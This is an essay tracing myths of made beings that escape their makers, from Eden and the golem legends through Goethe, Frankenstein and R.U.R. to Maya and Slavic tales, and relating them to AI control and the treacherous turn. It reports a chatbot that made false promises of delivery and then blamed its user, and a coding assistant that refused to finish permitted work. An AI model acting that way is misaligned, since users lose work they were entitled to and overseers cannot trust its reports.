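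The balance of power differs even more. God could direct, correct or stop the humans at any point, so Eden shows escape without loss of control. The disobedience also harms the creatures, whereas people fear that disobedient AI would harm its makers. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker partly recognize this. They are unsure whether God in their comparison corresponds to the programmer or the superintelligence, and they conclude that if God is the superintelligence, the real problem may be how to control God, and the answer may be that we can't. Norbert Wiener had already considered the same puzzle from the maker's side, in God's game against the Devil, his own creature.

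Developers can use two of God's remedies without perfect foresight. They can withhold something dangerous, as God does with the tree of life, and keep capable agents from working together, as he does at Babel. But they may not notice the danger in time or know exactly which ability to take away, whereas God did both at Babel.

For most of its history, the story of Adam encouraged people who wanted to make living things. Goodman's *Alchemy, Mythology, and Artificial Intelligence* describes how alchemists reasoned that if God could bring earth to life, they might be able to as well. Writings attributed to Jābir ibn Hayyān, the semi-legendary founder of Islamic alchemy, give instructions for doing so with a mould, smooth clay and a spinning sphere. Jewish tradition called Adam a golem when God had shaped his body but not yet given him a soul.

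## How did the golem become a servant that runs out of control?

The earliest golems never escape. In the Talmud, a collection of Jewish law and debate, and in medieval texts, pious men make a creature and then unmake it without trouble. The golem became a household servant only in the fifteenth or sixteenth century, and a dangerous one in seventeenth-century stories about a rabbi in Chelm. The most famous golem, the golem of Prague, is later still, and nobody has found it in print before the 1830s.

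### The man who could not answer

The word "golem" occurs once in the Bible, in Psalm 139, where the speaker says that God saw "my golem" in the womb. Gershom Scholem, who founded the modern study of Jewish mysticism, took the word to mean something shapeless. Moshe Idel, whose *Golem* (1990) is one of the main studies of the legend, thinks it may mean an embryo that already has a shape. Ambrus (2020) points out in *The Golem Legend and the Enigma of Facebook* that on either reading it is an unfinished human being.

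The Talmud has a story about an artificial man, though it doesn't use the word "golem". As translated in Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), a rabbi named Rava says that the righteous could create a world if they wished, but that sin separates people from God. Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer, and says, "You were created by one of our colleagues. Return to your dust!" In the next lines, two other rabbis study the Book of Creation every Sabbath eve and create a calf, which they eat.

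Rava's man harms nobody and does not escape. The man's silence shows only that Rava has fallen short. According to Idel, making a man who could speak would have been an act like God's creation of Adam, and so a test of Rava's religious perfection.

A work called the Book of Creation (*Sefer Yetzirah*) survives from some time between the third and sixth centuries. It teaches that God made the world by combining the 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet, which form 231 pairs, and it links the letters to parts of the human body. Abraham then creates with the letters as God did. Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, named this book as Rava's source, and many later readers treated it as a manual. Sefaria's *The Golem* includes an eleventh-century commentary by Judah bar Barzillai, in which Abraham studies the book alone and understands nothing until a voice from heaven speaks to him.

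The medieval mystics who tried to follow the manual did not want a servant. Scholem thought they were after an ecstatic experience, while Idel thinks they hoped to know God by repeating his act of creation. In his introduction to Siruela's Spanish edition of *Golem*, Idel describes making a golem as a technique, part magic and part mysticism, for creative contact with God. The danger the mystics feared was that the ritual could injure anyone who performed it.

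The erased letter also comes from the Middle Ages. The Hebrew word *emet*, "truth", is spelled aleph, mem, tav. Without the aleph, it becomes *met*, "dead". *The Golem in the age of artificial intelligence* (Vudka, 2020) retells a legend in which the sage Ben Sira and his companions make a man with *emet* on his forehead. This golem can speak, and he begs them never to do such a thing again, so they rub out the aleph and he turns to ashes. Ambrus describes an early thirteenth-century text in which an eloquent golem warns its makers that they might replace God as supreme creator, and suggests that they destroy it. In that text, the wordplay was about God, who is truth. Once people could make men themselves, they might declare him dead.

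The letter was originally part of a golem's argument against making golems. Nobody needed the letter as a safety device, because the golem wanted its makers to use it.

### The servant of Chelm

Elijah of Chelm, who died in 1583, was a *baal shem* ("master of the name"), a healer who worked wonders with the names of God. Three early accounts of his golem disagree about whether it was dangerous.

In the tamest version, an anonymous Polish kabbalist (a student of Jewish mysticism) reports hearing from several respectable people that Elijah had a golem that did hard work for him for a long time, with the word *emet* hanging from its neck. Elijah eventually took the word off "for a certain reason", which the kabbalist doesn't give, and the golem turned to dust. Ambrus, following Idel, dates the manuscript to between 1630 and 1660. Others date it about a century later, in which case the harmless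 version may not be the older one.

Christoph Arnold, a Christian scholar, tells the deadly version in a letter of 1674. He believes it is a general custom among Polish Jews to make a clay figure and bring it to life with prayers, fasts and the name of God. The figure can't speak, but it understands orders, does the housework and may not leave the house. It is very small at first but grows every day until it is bigger than anyone in the house, so they rub out the aleph before it becomes a threat. Elijah waited too long and had to use the trick with the boots, which killed him.

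The servant's growth causes two problems for this method of stopping it. First, the letter ends up out of the rabbi's reach, though he can get round this because the servant still obeys him. Second, rubbing out the letter leaves the clay behind, and each day he waits, there is more of it to fall on him. His trick for reaching the letter brings the clay directly over his head. If he had acted in the first week, there would have been only a small heap of clay.

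Arnold's golem carries out even the order that destroys it, so the fault is closer to neglected maintenance than to a badly worded command.

Jacob Emden, a German rabbi descended from Elijah, wrote down the family's version in 1748 as he had heard it from his father, Tzvi Ashkenazi. The golem keeps growing, and Elijah fears that it will destroy the whole world. He pulls the holy name from its forehead and it crumbles, but it scars his face first. Elijah fears much greater destruction than in Arnold's letter but suffers a much smaller injury. A family would prefer the version in which its ancestor survives. Emden's is the only one of the three versions in which the living golem hurts Elijah, though Emden does not claim that it meant to.

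The golem became dangerous at about the time it became a servant. Ambrus traces the danger to a tension between the golem's work, which made it more like a person, and its silent obedience, which made it less like one. He rejects the idea, which he had suggested elsewhere, that the golem punishes its maker's pride, because the makers in these tales are exceptionally pious. A simpler explanation may be that a servant has to be kept running, which gives something time to go wrong. Zeira got rid of Rava's man after one failed conversation, but a household that used a golem for housework had to keep it.

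### Prague

In the best-known legend about Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague (died 1609), often called the Maharal, his golem works all week, and every Friday evening he removes its life so that it can rest on the Sabbath. In many versions he does this by taking a slip of paper with God's name on it out of the golem's mouth. One Friday he forgets, and the golem runs wild. He stops it with difficulty and never puts it to work again. Even the early versions disagree about how much damage it did.

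The rabbi of Chelm could have stopped his servant on any day but kept putting it off. Loew's fixed routine worked every week until he missed it once. He had given the golem no orders for that evening, so it had none to disobey or misread.

The real Loew almost certainly had nothing to do with golems. *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature* (Leiman, 2010) answers ten supposed proofs, published in a rabbinic journal, that he made one. Loew wrote a great deal but never mentioned making a golem. Neither did his contemporaries, nor the rabbi from Prague who published the first full account of his life in 1745. In a sermon of 1780, another rabbi from the city, Yedidiah Tiah Weil, tried to prove that golems had existed close to his own time by naming two makers, Elijah of Chelm and Avigdor Kara, who had died in Prague in 1439. Weil did not name Loew, as he almost certainly would have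 if he had known the story.

Leiman suggests that people in Prague may have moved the legend from Kara, whom few remembered by then, to Loew, whose books were coming back into print after a long gap. Loew had already replaced a different wonder-worker in a tale about Prague Castle coming down from the sky.

The earliest firm printed evidence of the story dates from 1836, with a possible trace from 1835. Berthold Auerbach included it in his novel *Spinoza* in 1837, and several more versions followed in the early 1840s. People must have been telling the story before it was printed. In an earlier essay, *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London*, Leiman (2004) thought it probably went back at least to the second half of the eighteenth century, though if so, it had not reached Weil.

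The golem who protects Jews from their enemies seems to be even more recent. The Yiddish writer I. L. Peretz described one in an 1894 story, discussed in an essay in the Jewish journal Sapir. But the defender owes most of its fame to a 1909 book by the Polish rabbi Yudl Rosenberg, which changed the legend's direction for the rest of the century, according to the National Endowment for the Humanities' *golem revival*. In the book, Loew makes the golem in 1580 to fight the blood libel, the false accusation that Jews murdered Christians for their blood, and destroys it ten years later. Rosenberg presented this as an eyewitness account by Loew's son-in-law, from a manuscript in the Royal Library in Metz.

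Scholars generally regard the book as a literary hoax. Leiman found no sign that the library had ever existed, and a librarian he asked about it in Metz smiled at him with disdain. The cardinal who debates with Loew is also invented, and Rosenberg makes Rudolph II emperor in 1573, three years too early. A companion volume, supposedly from the same library, sends Loew to London in 1590 to recover stolen jewels. Rosenberg took its plot and character names from a story Arthur Conan Doyle published in 1899, and he has the thief use a camera in 1590.

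Leiman doesn't think Rosenberg meant to defraud anyone. A journal for Rosenberg's seventieth birthday, written with his help, listed both books as folk literature, and the people he wrote for regarded novels as a waste of time. But the hoax matters for arguments about AI, because writers often treat as an old legend the story of a powerful defender that turned on the people it was built to protect. The golem became famous as a defender only through Rosenberg's book, and in that book it never kills anyone.

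### From Golem Aleph to Facebook

Scholem himself made one of the first comparisons between a golem and a computer, in a speech at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel. The Wilson Quarterly's *Ignorance and Bliss* dates the speech to 1969, but the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal’s Robot* gives the exact day, 17 June 1965, and explains how it came about. When Scholem heard that the institute had finished a new computer, he suggested to Chaim Pekeris, who was in charge of the project, that he should name it Golem Aleph, or "Golem number one". Pekeris agreed, provided that Scholem came to the dedication and explained why. (Aleph is also the letter that kills a golem when someone rubs it out, which makes it an odd choice for luck.)

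Most of the speech is a comic list of comparisons. The old golem needed 22 letters and the new one, the computer, needed only 0 and 1, which Scholem called progress. Loew's golem grew, while Scholem expected computers to shrink. He doubted that Loew's golem could correct its mistakes, but the computer seemed able to learn, and he congratulated its makers on that. He complained that the institute had chosen applied mathematics, with its "sinister possibilities", over his own proposal for a department of demonology. Then he told the new golem and its creator to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world".

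Later writers quote Scholem's last line more solemnly than he probably meant it. Lüdicke (2016) mentions it in *The Golem Lives On*, an introduction to a museum catalogue that treats golems as inventions that get out of hand. Scholem was half joking, and he praised the machine's ability to learn, which Norbert Wiener had just found worrying in a book with "Golem" in its title.

The essay in Sapir goes further, arguing that nobody can make a golem without God's name and nobody can use the name without losing control, "because it transcends your control to begin with". The essay attributes its main example to a seventeenth-century legal ruling by Tzvi Ashkenazi. But it stresses the scratched face, a detail that matches the account Ashkenazi's son Emden wrote in 1748, so the example is probably Emden's version of his father's story. Arnold's letter is older than either man's writings, so the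 idea of a golem with too much power does go back to the seventeenth century.

The argument itself is harder to accept, because some golems in the same tradition cause no trouble. The Polish kabbalist's golem worked for years and fell apart when its maker wanted it to. Even in Arnold's account, most households erase the letter in time. In these sources, the outcome Sapir calls inevitable looks more like a risk that grows if the maker does nothing. The analogy would be stronger if it rested on the maker's ignorance, since a rabbi who borrows a power he doesn't understand has no good way of knowing how long he can safely wait.

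Vudka claims that the golem myth "has already predicted" the control problem, which is how to keep a very capable AI system from turning against people. He compares the golem's rebellion to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates only until it is strong enough to strike. But none of the golems in the older texts is waiting for a chance to strike. Vudka's examples of revolt come mainly from cinema, starting with Paul Wegener's 1920 silent film, in which the golem does his master's chores with growing anger until he breaks loose.

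Ambrus describes the old stories more accurately. He calls the golem a blind servant that obeys completely and still gets out of control, so he thinks it is a better model for present technology than Frankenstein's creature, who has a mind and a grievance. His example is Facebook, whose algorithms hold people's attention, as the company designed them to, and so help posts that provoke fear or anger spread faster than others. In 2016, Russian operators exploited this to influence voters in the United States and Britain.

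Whether that counts as an escape depends on what the company wanted. If it wanted only attention, it got what it asked for, like the man whose servant kept bringing him wine. Ambrus prefers to imagine Mark Zuckerberg, the founder, as well-meaning, like Loew. In that case, the algorithms followed his instructions literally and worked against his intentions.

Sovhyra, Vytkalov and colleagues (2026) give the most recent of these readings in *Golem & AI*. They open with a golem in Prague that destroys everything around it and kills its master, which combines the rampage from the Prague story with the death from the Chelm story. They also give a version in which Loew's golem is told to fetch water and floods the house, much as the broom does in Goethe's poem. They then treat errors and refusals by AI systems as a modern form of golem "disobedience", which is a strange label because the servant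 in the legend does everything it is told.

### Silence and speech

The biggest difference between the golem and today's AI systems is that the golem could not talk. Zeira recognised that Rava's man was a created being because it did not speak. Rabbi Naftali Zvi Herz wrote in a 1560 prayer book, which Sefaria quotes in translation, that people can make a creature with the Book of Creation, but only God can give it speech.

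The golem's silence also mattered in Jewish law. Tzvi Ashkenazi decided that a golem could not be one of the ten people required for certain communal prayers. He reasoned that if Rava's man had been human, Zeira would have committed murder, which was out of the question. In his view, the man was not human because a person had made him and no woman had given birth to him. Emden agreed and added that a golem has no intelligence, since it can't speak. In the late nineteenth century, Gershon Hanokh Leiner objected that Adam had no mother either. He thought that if Rava had been without sin, he could have made a complete human being, so a golem might in principle count toward the ten.

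A large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, has no body, and its main strength is the speech the golem lacked. The Jewish Link (2025) jokes that Rava's man failed to answer because Rava had not given him a model such as ChatGPT. With one, he would have passed Zeira's test, and Emden's reason for excluding him would no longer apply. Ashkenazi's still would, because it did not depend on speech. In 2020, Vudka compared Zeira's question to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and wrote that most AI systems still failed it. Chatbots have since become fluent enough that conversation is a poor way to tell a machine from a person.

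Speech changes the danger as well. The golem of Chelm can crush its master, but it can't speak, so it can't make him promises. Sovhyra and colleagues describe a case that is almost the reverse of a golem story. In 2024 a Slovenian filmmaker, Nenad Cicin-Sain, asked ChatGPT for a script and expected it within minutes. A golem would have started at once, without a word, and might have written far too much. ChatGPT asked for two or three weeks, and he gave it two. It then sent excuses and new promises but no pages, and finally told him that he had never set a clear deadline.

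This is not clearly disobedience either. Sovhyra and colleagues repeat the explanation that such models produce probable replies and could not keep track of a long task. Their other example looks more like a refusal. A programming assistant called Cursor wrote about 750 to 800 lines of code, then stopped and told its user that doing the rest for him could make him dependent. No golem in these stories learns its behavior from strangers, but journalists at Ars Technica thought Cursor had picked this up from online forums, where experts often tell beginners to solve their own problems.

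The closest match to a chatbot in the old texts is Ben Sira's golem, who, unlike the golem of Chelm, can talk. He warns his makers, and they believe him. Developers can likewise ask a chatbot what it is doing, but they need a way to check the answer. Cicin-Sain, for example, had only the chatbot's assurance that the script was coming.

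## How did Goethe, Shelley and Čapek make it a story about technology?

Between 1797 and 1920, three writers retold the story with makers who were neither gods nor holy men. The maker is a trainee in Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a science student in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, and a company with shareholders in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* In each, the harm comes from a process that the maker starts but only partly understands, not from a god's punishment. Goethe's poem is still about magic, but his apprentice treats it as a technique that anyone can learn by watching.

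### The broom

Goethe took the plot from Lucian, a Greek satirist of the second century. In Lucian's dialogue *The Lover of Lies*, an old man named Eucrates tells tall stories to a sceptical guest. He says he once travelled with an Egyptian holy man who could turn a broom or a pestle into a servant. Eucrates secretly overheard the spell and tried it on a pestle while the Egyptian was out. The pestle fetched water and would not stop, so he cut it in two and got two water carriers. The Egyptian came back and turned them into wood again. Eucrates says he could still bring a pestle to life, but the house would flood because he remembers only half the spell.

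In Goethe's *Der Zauberlehrling* (1797), the apprentice narrates the disaster as it happens. The old sorcerer has gone out, and the apprentice has noted his master's words and actions. He tells an old broom to stand on two legs, grow a head, and run to the river for water to fill the bath. He gives it a purpose but doesn't tell it when to stop. Soon every basin is full. He tells the broom in ordinary words to stand still, then realises he has forgotten the magic word that would turn it back.

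The apprentice now decides that the broom is wicked. He calls it spiteful and a creature from hell, and its face frightens him, though he had asked for it to have a head. The broom is still doing what it did when he was pleased with it. Because he thinks of it as an enemy, he splits it with an axe without knowing what keeps it going. Both halves then stand up, ready to work.

The old sorcerer comes home, sends the brooms back to their corner and says that only the master should call up spirits. This moral is reassuring because it assumes that an expert can stop what a beginner has started. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels dropped that assumption in *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), where they compared modern capitalist society to a sorcerer who can no longer control the powers he has summoned, which leaves no expert to stop them. A century later, Norbert Wiener used the apprentice to warn about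 machines that carry out orders too literally.

### Frankenstein's creature

Shelley was 18 when she began *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818) during a ghost-story contest near Geneva. The title page quotes Adam's question to God in Milton's *Paradise Lost*: "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay / To mould me man?" Shelley was more interested in what a maker owes his creation, whereas readers of Genesis had mostly asked what Adam owed his maker.

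Victor Frankenstein, a student at Ingolstadt in Germany, spends nearly two years assembling a body from parts he finds in dissecting rooms and slaughterhouses. He makes it eight feet tall because, as Oancea (2025) points out in *Frankenstein or Pygmalion?*, a larger frame is quicker to work on. The strength that later makes the creature hard to stop comes from this decision to save time. Victor sees that the unfinished body is ugly but carries on. When it opens its eyes he runs from the room, and when it comes to his bedside and stretches out a hand, he runs again.

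The creature hides beside a cottage and learns to speak by listening to the family inside, for whom it secretly gathers firewood. It overhears lessons on the history of empires and wonders how humans can be "so virtuous and magnificent, yet so vicious and base", a line that Liberties' *Monster of the Enlightenment* quotes. It reads *Paradise Lost* and compares itself first to Adam, then to Satan. It also reads Victor's journal and finds its own body described with disgust. The family's blind father receives it kindly, but the others come home and drive it away. It saves a girl from drowning, and a man with her shoots it. It swears revenge only after this. It kills Victor's young brother and plants evidence on a servant, Justine, who hangs for the murder.

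When the creature confronts Victor in the Alps, it tells him, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." Most of the evidence for this comes from the creature, which wants something from Victor, and Victor later warns another man not to trust its eloquence. But nothing in the novel contradicts its claim that it was once kind, and Shelley gives it the best speeches in the book.

In the popular version, Frankenstein is the name of the monster, which comes to life in a flash of lightning and lumbers about with bolts in its neck. Shelley's creature has no name and moves faster than any man. Victor works in rented rooms, without an assistant, and refuses to reveal his method. The flat head and the bolts come from the Boris Karloff films, which began in 1931. In the first of these, an assistant drops a healthy brain and steals a criminal's instead, so the violence seems to start with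 a faulty part that a careful inspection might have caught. Shelley's creature has no such fault, and would probably have passed any test of character Victor could have given it on the night it woke.

The creature strangles a child because of his family name and frames Justine, knowing that she is innocent. Modern readers who correct the films' portrayal of the creature sometimes go too far and treat it as simply a victim.

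Shelley changed the story when she revised Frankenstein in 1831. In the 1818 edition Victor's own arrogance is to blame, while in the revision he is more at the mercy of fate, according to the notes in Marymount University's annotated text of the first edition. The revision also dropped the lines from Milton. The lesson about makers' responsibility is therefore clearer in the first edition.

### Why Victor destroys the companion

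The creature asks Victor for a mate as ugly as itself. It promises that the two will go to the wilds of South America and never trouble anyone, and threatens to ruin his life if he refuses. Victor agrees and sets to work on an island in Orkney. With the female half finished, he stops and reasons carefully about the risks of completing her.

Victor made the first creature without knowing what its character would be, and he is about to do the same again. The creature has sworn to leave human society, but his companion will probably be able to think and reason, and might refuse to keep a bargain made before she existed. The two might hate each other, or she might leave him and give him a new grievance. If they do get on, they will want children, and "a race of devils" might make the existence of humanity "precarious and full of terror". Victor asks what right he has to put humanity in that danger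 for his own peace, and tears her to pieces while the creature watches through the window.

Victor's best point against making a second creature is that one creature's promise does not bind another, however alike they are. This also applies to AI developers, because one model's good behaviour is only limited evidence of how its successor will behave. Victor also sees that making the second creature would buy his own safety at the risk of later generations.

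But Frankenstein never estimates how likely any of this is, and he overlooks an obvious precaution. He is choosing the organs himself, so he could presumably build a companion who cannot have children. He also bases his expectations of her on a creature that had spent its life alone, whereas she would have had company from the start. Refusing is dangerous too, as the creature had warned him. It kills his best friend and then his bride, and his father dies of grief. If the danger to humanity was real, those deaths do not show that he chose wrongly, but he had no good way of telling how real it was.

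The novel's editors at Romantic Circles, an online collection of writing from the period, see plain racism in Victor's fear of a race of devils. They see it too in his feeling, soon after destroying the companion, that he again belongs to "a race of human beings". Oancea compares his attitude to the way colonists treated native peoples. The objection to "devils" is fair, since Victor knows nothing about the children he is describing. But his point about promises would still hold, because it applies to any new being that could think for itself.

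After Victor destroys the female companion he was making for the creature, it tells him, "You are my creator, but I am your master; – obey!" Victor refuses, but he can no longer control the creature, and he dies in the Arctic still trying to hunt it down.

### The company that makes workers

R.U.R. stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that manufactures artificial workers on an island and ships them all over the world. Čapek's word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, the unpaid labour that serfs owed their landlords. The factory makes its robots out of an artificial living substance rather than metal, and they look like people.

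Old Rossum, the scientist who discovered the substance, wanted to make complete human beings to prove that God was unnecessary. A younger Rossum, an engineer, saw that a worker does not need to feel happy or play music, so he left out those abilities and any others that would not make the company's product more profitable.

Harry Domin, the general manager, hopes to free people from work. His shareholders want dividends, factory owners want cheap labour, and governments buy robots as soldiers. Nobody plans to replace humanity, but people with nothing left to do stop having children, and the orders for robots keep coming in. As robots surround the house, the commercial director tells his colleagues that demand, not the company, determined how many robots they made. Unlike Victor or the apprentice, the maker here is an organisation, and it might have carried on even if any one of its managers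 had wanted to stop.

The managers don't fully understand their product either. From time to time a robot throws down whatever it is holding and grinds its teeth. Domin calls this a defect and has such robots scrapped. Helena, who came to the island to campaign for the robots and later marries him, thinks it may be the beginning of a soul. At her request, the head of research secretly makes some robots more like people, in the hope that they will understand humans better. These robots help lead the revolt. But the company had changed only a few hundred out of a vast number, and Čapek leaves unclear how much of the blame belongs to Helena's kindness, how much to the company's greed, and how much to the governments that taught robots to kill.

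In Čapek's play, the robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. But humans had begun to lose control long before the revolt, when they bought robots to do their work and then to fight their wars.

Čapek's robots also have the safeguard that Victor overlooked, since they cannot reproduce. This doesn't prevent the revolt, but it means the robots will die out after winning, because Helena has burned the only copy of the formula and Alquist cannot work it out again. In the last scene, two robots fall in love and each offers to die for the other. Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve. The play ends with the outcome Victor dreaded, but Čapek presents it as hopeful.

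### Reading *Frankenstein* in the age of AI

Of the three works, *Frankenstein* gets the most attention in current writing about AI. *Postnatural Intelligence*, in First Things, calls it the "genesis-book of artificial intelligence". Luzzi's TIME essay *AI's Frankenstein Moment* (2026) argues that the novel can help people understand AI and do something about it. Writers who draw a lesson from the novel disagree about what it is.

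The traditional lesson of these stories is that people should not overreach. World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023) credits Shelley with giving science fiction the job of warning us that our arrogance might create the beings that undo us. The essay adds that such stories put more emphasis on promising a "mind-blowing and epic" future than on the warning. If so, they may attract people to the work they are supposed to discourage.

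Guillermo del Toro, whose film of *Frankenstein* came out in 2025, also emphasises arrogance. In a clip played that October in WBUR's radio discussion *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?*, he says he worries less about artificial intelligence than about "natural stupidity", and that he wanted Victor to resemble the "tech bros" in some ways. The film adds a war profiteer who pays for Victor's experiments because he hopes to live for ever. On the programme, the critic Scott Collura compared this character to a venture capitalist. Shelley's Victor has no investor and no deadline, so the motive the film adds is closer to *R.U.R.* than to the novel.

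A second group of writers thinks Victor's mistake came after he made the creature. The Star's *Can AI developers avoid Frankenstein's fateful mistake?* (2025) states the lesson as "don't walk away from what you create". Patricca (2026), in *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster*, agrees that Victor's great failure was to abandon the creature, and adds that "we are Victor now". The French philosopher Bruno Latour had made a similar case years earlier.

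This reading fits the first half of the novel very well, because the creature does no harm until people have rejected it repeatedly. It fits the Orkney scene badly, because there Victor decides not to bring a companion for the creature to life. If his only duty was to stand by what he made, perhaps he should have finished the companion and looked after both of them, and a writer who offers AI developers this lesson ought to say whether that would have been wise. Victor himself can't decide what the lesson is, since on his deathbed he warns an explorer against ambition, even in science, and then says that another may succeed where he failed.

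The novelist Jeanette Winterson thinks the maker of an artificial life form should do much more than stay with it. In an interview carried by Correio Braziliense's *A escritora que desafia o pessimismo sobre o futuro da inteligência artificial* (2026), she says the maker should name it, educate it and introduce it to the world, which in her view goes far beyond aligning it with our values. She also believes that AI is just a tool, which is hard to reconcile with these duties because a tool doesn't need to be introduced to the world.

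Swissinfo's article on *Frankenstein* uses the novel to discuss who is responsible when a creation does harm. In it, Elisabeth Bronfen, a literary scholar in Zurich, says that Shelley sympathizes with the creature, which speaks poetically while Victor sounds like a fanatic. The article also describes Victor asking a Geneva magistrate for justice and learning that nothing can be done. It concludes from this that the creature cannot be legally responsible. But in the novel the magistrate promises to punish the creature if he can catch it, and doubts only that he can. His problem is enforcement, which better laws alone would not solve.

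*Why Frankenstein still matters in the age of AI*, published in Pearls and Irritations, presents the novel as mainly about what it is like to be conscious. The creature gets its revenge but still wants "love and fellowship". On this reading, the novel is less about control, and its relevance to AI depends on whether AI systems can suffer, which we may not be able to tell from their behaviour alone.

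In a remark reposted by Willison (2024), the investor James Cham calls *Frankenstein* a terrific book that drew on people's worries about electricity but didn't help anyone make better policies for it. He fears that many critics of AI are repeating this. The comparison is a little unfair, as Shelley never says that Victor uses electricity. Still, the advice "don't walk away" leaves out what a developer who stays should do, such as which tests to run or when to switch a system off.

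### The statue that does not rebel

Oancea compares Victor with Pygmalion, a sculptor in Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, to explain when a creation becomes threatening. Pygmalion carves a woman out of ivory, more beautiful than any real one, and falls in love with her. He is too timid to ask Venus, the goddess of love, for the statue itself, so he prays for a wife like it. Venus understands what he wants, and when he next kisses the statue, the ivory softens and the woman opens her eyes, seeing daylight and her lover at the same moment. Galatea, as later writers named her, marries him and never rebels.

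Both creations look to their makers when they wake, but Pygmalion greets Galatea with a kiss, while Victor flees from his creature. Oancea suggests that Galatea might have turned out like the creature if Pygmalion had run away. Her other explanation is that Victor's creature is stronger than he is and can challenge him, whereas Galatea never competes with Pygmalion. She thinks we fear artificial beings when they threaten to surpass us.

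These explanations lead to different advice. If love made the difference, developers should treat their systems well, but if rivalry did, they should avoid building anything stronger than themselves. Two stories are too few to tell which explanation is right, especially as Galatea also has a goddess's approval and a beautiful body, and never speaks in Ovid's version. She may be peaceful because she is loved, or because Ovid gives her no wishes that could conflict with her husband's. Victor's childhood also counts against the simpler version of the love explanation. In the novel his parents adore him (del Toro gives him an abusive father instead), yet he abandons the creature that depends on him.

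Oancea connects caring for a creation with Nick Bostrom's argument that people should design a superintelligence to protect human values, since they could not hope to restrain it afterwards. She compares this to bringing up children with strong morals instead of watching them constantly. But Victor's creature is kind before anyone has taught it anything, and Venus, not Pygmalion, gives Galatea whatever character she has. Neither maker has to give his creation the right values, as Bostrom asks developers to do.

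## Is the pattern found in every culture?

Nobody has shown that the pattern is found in every culture. Made beings or tools turn on people in stories from Guatemala, Greenland, India, Japan and Russia, so it extends beyond the Greeks, the Bible and the golem. But people in several of the same places also told stories about made beings that behave well, and some of the matching stories probably share a source.

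### The revolt of the pots

The most elaborate case is in the *Popol Vuh*, the sacred book of the K'iche' Maya of Guatemala. The gods want creatures that can speak their names and worship them. The animals only squawk and roar, so the gods condemn them to be eaten. A person made of mud talks without understanding and dissolves in water. The gods then carve people out of wood. These people can talk and have children, but they have no minds and forget who made them. The gods send a flood, and the wooden people's belongings join the attack. The grindstones say they will grind their owners like maize. The dogs complain that they went hungry because they could not speak, and they bite their owners.

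The gods in the Popol Vuh see the wooden people as a failed experiment. The wooden people hardly disobey, since they can't understand what the gods want. Their dogs and grindstones attack them in retaliation for cruel treatment, but the gods never lose control. The gods finally succeed with people made of maize, but these people see so far and understand so much that the gods fear they will become equals, and cloud their eyes. In Genesis, God has a similar worry about Adam and also acts before Adam can displace him.

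In the sixteenth century, the Spanish friar Bartolomé de las Casas recorded a belief that there would be another destruction, by fire, and that grindstones and pots would again turn on the people who used them.

The K'iche' wrote down the *Popol Vuh* after the Spanish conquest, when missionaries were already teaching Genesis, so its flood might owe something to the Bible. Its revolt of the objects almost certainly has no biblical source. Quilter (2017) argues in *The Moche Revolt of the Objects* that art from the Moche culture of northern Peru shows a version of this story, and the Moche had disappeared centuries before Europeans arrived. He regards it as a common and ancient Native American myth in which the sun dies and objects then rise against humans.

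### A weapon, a gift and a hungry child

In Greenland, a sorcerer could secretly build a monster called a tupilaq from bone, skin, sinew and sometimes the remains of dead children. He chanted it to life and put it into the sea to kill a particular enemy. If the enemy had stronger magic, he could send it back to kill its maker, who could still save himself by confessing in public. None of the five forms of escape fits this exactly, because the tupilaq still hunts as its maker intended, but for someone else, like a stolen weapon that can find its own target. Inuit shamans were also said to bring to life an animal carving called a kikituk and use it to kill. It destroyed the victim's heart, then waited for the shaman to return for it, and apparently did not turn on its owner.

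The Indian demon Bhasmasura is born, in some accounts, from the ash on the god Shiva's body. Shiva, pleased with his devotion, offers him a gift, and Bhasmasura asks for the power to burn to ashes anyone whose head he touches. He then wants to try it on Shiva. Vishnu, another god, takes the form of a beautiful dancer and gets the demon to copy her movements until he puts his hand on his own head. The story is closest to displacement, since Bhasmasura would have destroyed the god who gave him his power, but he breaks no order. Shiva made the mistake by granting the request exactly as the demon worded it.

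Medieval Japanese storytellers described household tools that acquired spirits after about a hundred years of use. In one illustrated tale, tools thrown out in a year-end cleaning take revenge by killing humans and their animals, but later repent and become Buddhists. A related creature, the boroboroton, is a tattered quilt that feels neglected and tries to strangle whoever is asleep in the room. These are clear cases of retaliation, but against owners who discard things rather than the craftsmen who made them. Some of these spirits are harmless, including an old zither that grows a demon's face.

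In the Russian tale of the Clay Boy, a childless old couple make a boy out of clay. He comes to life and eats all their food, then eats them and their neighbours, until a goat butts him and breaks him open. Otesánek, a Czech tale by the nineteenth-century writer Karel Jaromír Erben, has nearly the same plot, but the child is made from a log. Both creations are runaways. A child with a normal appetite would have caused the couple no trouble, but this one grows too big for them to stop.

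### The made beings that behave

Other childless couples in Slavic tales have much better luck. In a Ukrainian story, a wife asks her husband to carve a log and lays it in a cradle, and by the next day it has become a boy called Ivasyk-Telesyk. He grows up and feeds his parents by fishing. The danger comes from a snake that imitates his mother's voice to lure him ashore. In another Ukrainian tale, an old man makes a bull out of straw and tar at his wife's request, and the couple's life improves when a bear gets stuck to it.

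The University of Colorado's *ATU 703* covers couples who make a child out of snow. In one of its tales, a couple named Marusha and Youshko want a daughter, watch boys building a snowman, and make a small one of their own. In the best-known Russian version, the snow girl comes to life and later melts, without endangering anyone else.

These stories all start with an old or childless couple who make something at home, but only the clay boy and the Czech log eat anyone. The couples wish for a child and make one whether the story ends well or badly. The other tales don't support the idea that Slavic villagers thought it dangerous to make a child, though a reader who knew only the Clay Boy might conclude that.

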